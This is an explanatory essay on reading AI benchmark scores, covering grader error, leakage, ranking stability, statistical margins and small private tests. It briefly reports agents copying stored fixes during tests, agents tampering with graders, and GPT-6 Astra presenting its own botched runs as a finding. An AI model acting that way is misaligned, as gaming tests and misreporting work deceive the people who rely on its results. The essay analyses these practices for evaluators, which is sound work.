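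If a grader rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, a published score of 70% implies a true score of p = 0.60 / 0.85, or about 71%, so the two kinds of error nearly cancel. If the grader accepts 30% of wrong answers instead, p = 0.40 / 0.65, or about 62%, so the published score is about 8 points too high.

The same grader can overrate a weak model and underrate a strong one, because the weak model gives more wrong answers that the grader might accept and fewer correct ones that it might reject. If the grader accepts a fraction f of wrong answers and rejects a fraction g of correct ones, the errors cancel for a model whose true accuracy is p = f / (f + g). Models below that accuracy score too high. The table shows this for two graders.

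| Items really answered correctly | Score if f = 10% and g = 5% | Score if f = 5% and g = 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35.5% | 26% |
| 60% | 61% | 47% |
| 90% | 86.5% | 68% |

This helps explain why weak tests mattered so much in 2024. If the 82 GPT-4 fixes with leaked solutions were correct and the tests rejected no correct fix, then the tests accepted only 78 of 2,121 wrong answers, or 3.7%. These made up almost a third of the passes because GPT-4 failed most items. For a model that correctly solves 90% of the items, the same error rate would raise the score by only 0.4 percentage points. As models improve, tests that reject correct answers become the larger problem.

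The correction assumes that f and g are accurate for the model being scored. If a small sample shows only that f is between 2% and 18%, a model that scores 70% with g at 5% could have answered anywhere from 68% to 73% of the questions correctly. Rates measured on one model may also be wrong for another, and sometimes the formula then gives an impossible result. If SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct fixes and accepted no wrong ones, a model that scored 80.3% would have solved 106% of the tasks. The rejection rate must have been lower for that model, perhaps because it had learned some of the hidden requirements.

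In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt describes a limit to correcting an LLM judge with a sample of human grades. When the models being tested are at least as good as the judge, even the best correction is worth no more than doubling the number of answers that people grade. The judge can therefore replace at most half of the human grading in the cases where human grading is most needed.

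### Correcting a score for leakage

Leakage needs a separate correction, because leaked answers can be correct. Let c be the share of items that leaked and r the model's success rate on them. If p is now the success rate the model would have without leakage, and the grader makes no mistakes, then

s = (1 − c)p + cr.

A model that would solve 50% of the items without a leak scores 59% if 20% of the items have leaked and it solves 95% of those (0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.95), a gain of 9 points. A model that would solve 90% without a leak gains only 1 point under the same conditions.

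A reader can correct a score for grading errors first and then for leakage. In the first example above, a published score of 70% meant that about 71% of the answers were correct. If 20% of the items had leaked and the model solved 95% of those, it would have solved about 64% without the leak.

This calculation assumes that the leaked items are as difficult as the rest and that the grader is equally accurate on both. The `edit_only` item shows how the second assumption can fail. The calculation also requires a good estimate of r, the success rate on leaked items. A value of 95% is plausible when an agent has just read the answer, but much too high for a model that encountered it once in training and did not retain it. Most developers publish neither c nor r, so the formula is more useful for testing how much leakage could matter than for producing a corrected score.

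### Hardt's case for rankings

Even if the scores are wrong, the ranking of the models might still be right. According to statistical theory, test data should be kept locked away, but researchers put it online and reused it for years. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" (quoted in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026)). In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) accepts that this reuse can give a distorted picture of what models can do, but argues that benchmarks worked anyway because they ranked models correctly.

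His main evidence comes from image recognition. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was the field's leading benchmark in the 2010s. Models that did better on it usually did better on other image collections too, although each model's accuracy varied between collections. Researchers later built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that resembled ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

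Rankings can survive grading errors if f and g are the same for every model. In the grading formula, the measured gap between two models is then the true gap multiplied by 1 − f − g. If f is 10% and g is 5%, a true gap of 10 points appears as 8.5 points. The order stays the same as long as f and g add up to less than 100%. Leakage that affects every model equally also preserves the order. In the leakage example, two models that would solve 55% and 50% of the items without leakage would score 63% and 59%.

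But if only the weaker model benefits from the leak, it scores 59% and overtakes the other, which scores 55%. So the argument depends on whether the faults affect all models alike. In the ImageNet experiments they largely did, because researchers trained every model on the same images. Developers of language models each choose their own training data, and Hardt accepts that this threatens the stability of the rankings.

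### Unequal preparation

Some models can be better prepared for a benchmark than others even if no test items leak. A developer who knows that customers look at exam-style benchmarks may add thousands of other exam questions to the training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They do not consider it cheating, but it gives some models an advantage.

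Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 models from before and after November 2023, when developers began to describe such practices more openly. At the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU's exam questions and 19 points higher on GSM8K's word problems. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, with about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to about half a point on each benchmark.

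A further experiment suggests that familiarity with the format mattered more than memory of the test items. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the usual method is to check which answer a model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The newer models had no advantage under this method, but they scored higher than the older ones when the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice, with all the options listed. If the newer models had memorised the answers, they should have been ahead in both formats.

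Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested whether equal preparation makes rankings more consistent. They ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks, none of them about programming, and measured how well each pair of benchmarks agreed. Their measure was Kendall's tau,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs of models that both benchmarks put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders. Perfect agreement gives 1 and random orders give about 0.

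With the models as released, the average agreement between benchmarks was 0.52, so two benchmarks ranked about 76% of pairs of models in the same order. After the models received equal training for each benchmark, the average rose to 0.76, or 88% of pairs. Agreement rose from 0.62 to 0.80 between the two medical benchmarks and from 0.55 to 0.84 between the two mathematics benchmarks. It rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

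This supports Hardt's view that benchmarks can rank language models consistently, but only after extra training that published leaderboards omit. The models also ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, which makes them easier to rank than a group of similar leading models. Zhang and colleagues had excluded six benchmarks on which the extra training gave odd results, such as many models failing to improve. That may have made the method look somewhat more reliable than it is.

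The choice of training data can also affect the score. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained the same small model on 1,000 examples from different collections, and its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. They propose a method that needs only one question with a known answer. After practising on that question, the model answers each of the benchmark's other questions many times and learns to favour its most common answer to each. With this method, accuracy varied by less than a point depending on which question the model practised on first.

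Using this method, Wang and Heckel compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with versions that other researchers had trained further to reason better. In the published scores, those versions led by an average of 27 points. Most of that lead disappeared after equal preparation, which suggests that much of it reflected familiarity with the task. One version, trained on a stronger model's answers, stayed ahead.

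Lack of preparation can also hide ability. On a clinical benchmark that involved diagnosing patients from their histories, examinations and test results, some untuned models did poorly at first but were about as accurate as doctors after Wang and Heckel's preparation. Their original scores were accurate for someone who wanted to use the models unchanged, but too low as a measure of what the models could learn to do.

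### Where rankings break down

Cursor's results show that run-time leakage can change a ranking. Jain lists the SWE-bench Multilingual scores of 18 combinations of model and effort setting, with and without access to stored fixes. When access was removed, the top three stayed in the same order, but Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from 9th to last, and Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum effort rose from 15th to 8th. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is about 0.61, so about 80% of pairs kept their order. Chance probably contributed to the changes, because much of the reshuffling was among models with similar scores. Without access, those ranked 8th to 18th were within 4.5 points of each other.

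Models also differ in how often they look for a stored answer. In Datacurve's sample, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the fix from the version history in about 18% of its successes and Opus 4.6 in about 25%, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. But Cursor found that Opus 4.6 lost less than a point without access to the fixes. The two tests used different harnesses, but Opus 4.6 may also have copied fixes it could have written itself. How often a model copies therefore doesn't reliably predict how far its rank will fall.

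Leaks of test questions into training data don't always change the order of models. When the consortium behind Soofi S withdrew its GPQA results, every model in its comparison kept its rank. A fault reverses the order of two models only if it favours the weaker one by more than the true gap between them, so large leads are more likely to survive than small ones. Leading models are often only a point or two apart.

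Even a well-repaired benchmark may not separate models whose scores are this close. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.3 97.5% to 95.6% in one harness and lost 96.0% to 96.6% in another. The choice of tasks can matter more. Gemini 3.8 Flash slightly led Claude Sonnet 5 on the full set, 94.9% to 93.2%, but Sonnet 5 led 88.2% to 58.8% on the 51 hardest tasks. Dan and colleagues selected those tasks partly because several models failed them, so that gap may be exaggerated. Still, the many easy tasks in the full set hid a large difference between the two models.

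Combining several benchmarks into one ranking can make the ranking unstable, even without leakage or grading errors. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) compare such a ranking to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. The more differently the tasks rank the models, the more easily an irrelevant change, such as adding a weak model, can alter the order at the top.

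Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's rank over three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two tasks and loses on the third, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two weaker models join. They come last on the first two tasks, but on the third they finish behind B and ahead of A. A's ranks are now 1, 1 and 4, which average 2, while B's are still 2, 2 and 1, which average 1.67. B takes the lead, although A's and B's answers haven't changed.

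## How should a reader use a published score?

Published scores are good enough to draw up a shortlist of models. They are rarely enough to choose between two models a few points apart, and they don't reliably predict how often a model will succeed in someone's own work. This is partly because chance affects scores, even on a benchmark with clear prompts, a perfect grader and no questions leaked into training data.

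### Chance and the number of items

Suppose a model passes 140 of 200 items, a score of 70%. On another 200 items of the same kind, it would probably score a little more or less. If the items are a random sample, the typical size of this variation is the standard error,

SE = √(s(1 − s) / n),

where s is the score and n the number of items. Here it is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from roughly 64% to 76%. To halve its width, a benchmark needs four times as many items.

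Running the model several times on the same 200 questions averages out the randomness in its answers, but it doesn't reduce the error that comes from which questions were chosen. Questions that share material carry less information than unrelated ones. If the 200 questions come from 40 patient records, five to a record, a model that misreads a record may get all five wrong. With m questions per group and a correlation r between results within a group, the variance of the score grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. If r is 0.3, that factor is 2.2, so the 200 questions give about as much information as 91 unrelated ones, and the margin of error rises from 6 points to 9.

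Now suppose a second model scores 66% on the same 200 items. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives a margin of about 9 points on the 4-point gap. But both models faced the same items, so items that both passed or both failed don't contribute to the gap. If b is the number of items that only model A passed and c the number that only model B passed, the gap is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

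SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The same 4-point gap can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how often the models differ:

| Only A passed | Only B passed | 95% margin on the gap | Chance of so uneven a split if the models are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | ±3.3 points | 4% |
| 14 | 6 | ±4.3 points | 12% |
| 30 | 22 | ±7.0 points | 33% |

The last column comes from McNemar's test, which treats each item that only one model passed as a coin toss. Baltes and colleagues recommend the test for pass-or-fail results. They also want researchers to repeat their experiments and justify the number of repetitions. But Cao and others, whose survey they cite, found that 64% of 572 code benchmarks reported a single run without controlling for randomness.

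Readers can do this comparison only if someone publishes each model's result on every item. Otherwise, they can combine the margins of error of the two scores as √(m₁² + m₂²). The combined margin is usually too wide, because models tend to fail the same hard items, so a gap smaller than this margin doesn't show that the models are equal.

### Drawing up a shortlist

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so a model that ranks near the top on several benchmarks will probably do well on another. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) uses this pattern to predict a model's missing scores from its existing ones. *TRUEBench* (2025), which tests models as workplace assistants, ranked them in much the same order as GPQA and MMLU-Pro did, with rank correlations above 0.9. Its correlation with people's votes on Chatbot Arena was lower, at 0.74.

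High correlations across a long list of models can hide complete disagreement about the leaders. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two benchmarks. With 30 models, two benchmarks that put the top five in exactly opposite orders, and agree on all the others, still have a correlation of 0.99. Such figures are good evidence that a benchmark can separate strong models from weak ones, which is all a shortlist needs.

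Agreement is lower for particular occupations. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) generated a benchmark for each occupation and found an average correlation of 0.67 with GDPval scores for the same occupations. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) found that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, did not necessarily rank higher in people's votes.

An overall index can also hide the strength that a buyer needs. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A software company that looked only at the overall index would have preferred the model that was weaker at software engineering.

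Scores for single fields are more relevant than overall scores but less precise, as with GDPval's occupations. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes GDPx, which has about 19 tasks in each of 11 fields, such as law, finance and chip design. With so few tasks, a score of 70% in one field has a margin of error of about 21 points.

Keeping too many models on the shortlist is safer than keeping too few. An extra model means one more trial, but a buyer who drops the best model at this stage may never find out. A reasonable shortlist includes every model within the margin of error of the leader on the benchmark closest to the intended work, plus the leader on a second benchmark with a different maker and grader. The scores compared on each benchmark should come from one tester, because public scores mix different prompts, harnesses, judges and effort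 settings, as *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* warns.

### Do higher scores mean better results at work?

Comparing benchmarks with each other can't show whether a higher score helps anyone. Epoch AI tested this more directly by giving six models tasks from its staff's work and grading the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, all six fell short of that standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's index.

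In an earlier round, in October, the predecessors of these two models tied with an average of 65%, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). That round had only 11 tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). If the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, 11 tasks give a margin of error of about 17 points. Unless the November round had many more tasks, chance could explain a good part of the new gap. The November result is a reason to doubt that models with the same index score perform equally well at work, but it doesn't measure how wrong the index is.

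A score of 65% also didn't mean that 65% of the work was ready to use, because a report can satisfy many criteria and still reach a worthless conclusion. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

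In a 2025 randomised study by Bean, Payne and others, 1,298 people in Britain worked through descriptions of medical problems. The three models in the study, which included GPT-4o, identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on their own. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used whatever source they liked. Many users gave the model only part of the information in the description. Today's models are much stronger and may ask better questions, but a test that gives the model all the facts still doesn't measure how well it can get them from a user.

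On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 of these developers on GitHub before, during and after the suspension, and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. This design removes the effects of lasting differences between developers and of changes that affected everyone on the same day.

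Hua measured the share of proposed code changes that were merged into a project within seven days. Access to Fable 5 raised this share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). Among developers who moved to newer models at five other releases, the share changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2).

These results are weaker evidence against benchmarks than the paper's title suggests, because the acceptance rate had almost no room to improve. Developers who upgraded were already getting 94.5% of their changes accepted. In a sample of 2,019 changes, the developers who wrote them accepted 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A better model might have written cleaner code or saved hours of work without raising the acceptance rate. The number of accepted changes per week had more room to grow, and it rose by 2.4% among developers who upgraded, compared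 with those who didn't. The interval ran from −4.9% to +10.2%, so a useful gain remains possible.

The best evidence that stronger models help people comes from *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR randomly assigned participants Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a script for training a model run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because assignment was random, better programmers choosing the newer model can't explain the difference. But this was a pilot on one technical task, and comparing two models can't establish how much time each additional benchmark point saves.

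Fable 5, which scores higher than Opus 4.8 on coding, also did better on freelance work outside programming. The Center for AI Safety tests agents on projects such as architecture, video and graphic design, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's. Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of the projects and Opus 4.8 on 8.3%.

The models' ranking was much more informative than the size of their scores. Fable 5 had scored 78.6% on GDPval's public tasks but completed a far smaller share of freelance projects. A large gap between published scores can support the prediction that one model will do better than another, but a reader who needs the success rate has to test the model on the work in question.

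### What should accompany a score

Several proposals would make scores easier to interpret. The guidelines that Baltes and 21 colleagues wrote for software engineering studies distinguish requirements from recommendations. They require researchers to explain why a benchmark and its metric suit their question, and to discuss whether the score is reliable and valid. It isn't enough that earlier papers used the same benchmark.

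Researchers should define the ability they want to measure, explain how they chose the items, and compare the model with a simpler tool where one exists. They should also sort the failures by cause. If a model fails a bug-fixing benchmark mainly because it loses track of long files, the score reflects its ability to follow long files as much as its ability to fix bugs. This advice also applies to benchmarks that don't involve code.

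Angulo and colleagues propose a short form to accompany each published score, with four fields:

- **Groups of items.** The developer gives separate results for groups such as common and rare diseases, with the number of items and the margin of error for each.
- **Effort.** This field records the harness and its version, the computing budget, the number of attempts and the way of choosing among them.
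- **Leakage.** For each of the five routes, the entry is "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable".
- **Regeneration.** The developer states whether it has published a procedure for making new items.

A developer can answer "unknown" on the form, but should say whether nobody could know, nobody checked, or the information is confidential. This makes it easier to be candid about a closed model's training data. But the form relies on honest reporting, because outsiders can't verify most entries.

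The form is also easy to fill in too generously. Angulo and colleagues' sample record for a clinical genetics benchmark lists run-time leakage as controlled because the network was off and someone reviewed the transcripts. But nobody monitored the boundary of the test environment, so under the form's rules the entry should be "unknown". A program that checks completed forms flags this mistake.

The audit by Angulo and colleagues, which found few full accounts of precautions against leakage, also covered the other three fields. Of the 38 documents, only 39% fully reported scores by group, 13% fully reported the effort and 11% fully reported the regeneration procedure. Most (92%) gave some information on effort, so a reader often learns something about the set-up but not enough to repeat it. Papers introducing benchmarks generally disclosed the most, and developers' system cards the least.

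The form doesn't cover tampering with the grader. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US standards agency, distinguished between agents that obtain the solution during a test and agents that exploit the grader. Angulo and colleagues adopt the same distinction because the remedies differ. Blocking access to solutions doesn't stop an agent from altering the file that records its result, so a score needs a separate statement about the grader's security.

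Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail. The audit trail should list the results of any manual review, the items removed, the details that tests require but prompts omit, the precautions against leakage and the remaining uncertainty. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard should give a second score for that part. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI's audits of the two SWE-bench versions fell short of this because OpenAI published its conclusions without labelling the individual tasks, so other people couldn't remove the broken tasks and recalculate the scores.

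Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on a private software benchmark, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It didn't give results for competitors' models or explain how it had built or checked the benchmark. A private benchmark may well leak less than a public one, but without an audit trail a reader can't tell whether it was designed carefully or favors the company's own models.

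An audit trail helps only if somebody competent reads it, and most buyers won't. Independent reviewers could read it for them. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI announced eight benchmark reviews in October 2026. Epoch AI verified one benchmark, judged three flawed and couldn't reach a verdict on four for lack of information.

### Six questions, and one score to try them on

A reader can check the main points in a few minutes without filling in a form. The example in the table, from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page, is APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting.

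| Question | Answer for APEX-Agents |
|---|---|
| What did the model have to do? | Tasks that take a professional several hours, with Google's office software |
| How large is the margin of error? | About 5 points either way |
| How does the grader decide, and how often is it wrong? | Not in the leaderboard summary, which links to a paper |
| Could the model have seen the answers? | Possibly, since the summary links to a dataset on Hugging Face |
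| Which harness and settings did the tester use? | The summary links to code and lists each model's effort setting |
| Who produced the score, and who has checked it? | Mercor, which sells data to AI developers; the summary names no outside check |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 75.5% ± 4.7, followed by Opus 5.5 with 73.5% ± 4.9 and Fable 5.1 with 68.6% ± 4.9. If these are 95% margins, they are about the size that 320 separate pass-or-fail tasks would give.

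These scores are useful evidence for a bank or law firm drawing up a shortlist. Opus 5 scored 65.8% ± 5.1, which is 9.7 points behind the leader and well outside their combined margin of 6.9. Fable 5.1 is 6.9 points behind the leader, at the edge of their combined margin, so it belongs on the shortlist with the leader.

A reader can't use the scores to choose between Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, because the scores differ by 2 points and their combined margin of error is 6.8 points. Comparing the models task by task would reduce the margin, but with 320 tasks, a gap this small would be distinguishable from chance only if the models' results differed on just a handful of tasks. Price, speed or a private test is a better basis for the choice.

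A law firm also shouldn't expect Sonnet 5.5 to complete three quarters of its work. Lawyers' tasks make up only part of the benchmark, and the firm may have different kinds of documents, have stricter standards, and not use Google software. The firm would also need to know how the grader scores work that is mostly right before relying on the figure, because changing that rule alone can double a score, as the DAYJOB leaderboards showed.

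### Building a small private test

Epoch AI's *how close is ai to taking my job* suggests choosing tasks that people do regularly, testing how well a model does them, and repeating the test as models improve. For example, an accounting office that wants a model to check suppliers' invoices against their contracts and report discrepancies could test it on invoices drawn at random from the past year. If staff pick the invoices from memory, they will tend to choose unusual ones, and the score will be a poor guide to how the model would do in an ordinary week.

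Some rare cases, such as invoices in a foreign currency, matter more than their number suggests. The office can add extra examples of them to the test, but it should report those results separately or weight them by how often such cases occur. Otherwise a test with many difficult cases will underestimate the model's everyday success rate.

Before running any model, the office should write down what a correct result must contain and which errors are serious enough to fail it. A colleague should then try several of the tasks using only the prompt. The office should also mix in some of the staff's own past work, without names and in random order, so that graders apply the same standard to the staff and the model. A model that passes 75% of the time is close to staff who pass 78% of the time, but well below staff who pass 99%.

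The office should test the models in the same harness, with the same tools and files, that it will use afterwards. If it adjusts the prompt, it should do so on separate practice invoices. It should also keep the test items off public websites and check whether the model's provider may train on what customers send. Past invoices have an advantage over exam questions because their answers are unlikely to be online.

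The number of items depends on the purpose. To estimate a success rate to within a margin m, the office needs about

n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / m²

items. If it expects a score around 70%, that comes to 36 items for a margin of 15 points, 81 for 10 points and 323 for 5 points.

Comparing two models requires a different calculation. Let D be the share of items that exactly one of the models passes, and δ the true gap between their success rates. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none, the office needs about

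n = 7.85 × D / δ²

items, all of which both models attempt.

| True gap | Items needed if D is 20% | Items needed if D is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 40 | 60 |
| 10 points | 160 | 240 |
| 5 points | 630 | 940 |

A trial with 30 items gives a first estimate of D. Testing both models on the same items greatly reduces the number needed. With separate sets, detecting a gap between 70% and 60% would take about 350 items per model. Detailed grades can reduce the number further. If each result is marked out of 100 and the difference between the models' marks has a standard deviation of 25, about 50 items are enough to detect an average gap of 10 marks.

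For most small organisations, grading 100 items is a sensible target. That is enough to show whether a model succeeds on roughly half, three quarters or nearly all of the work, and to detect a large difference between two models. If the two look equal after 100 items, the difference is probably too small to justify grading hundreds more, unless the organisation will use the model on a very large scale.

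A hundred items are too few to rule out rare but costly errors. If a model makes no serious mistakes on n items, the highest error rate r still plausible at the 95% level satisfies (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n. After 100 invoices without a serious mistake, the true rate could still be about 3%, or 300 mistakes in 10,000 invoices. Where one such mistake could cost more than the model saves, a person should keep checking its work, which will also gradually enlarge the sample.

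The test also has to change as models improve. Hong and colleagues report that Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from its set because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and that Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step. Removing such tasks makes new models easier to tell apart but lowers the average score, so to track progress, a tester has to rerun the older models on the revised set or keep a fixed group of items in every round.
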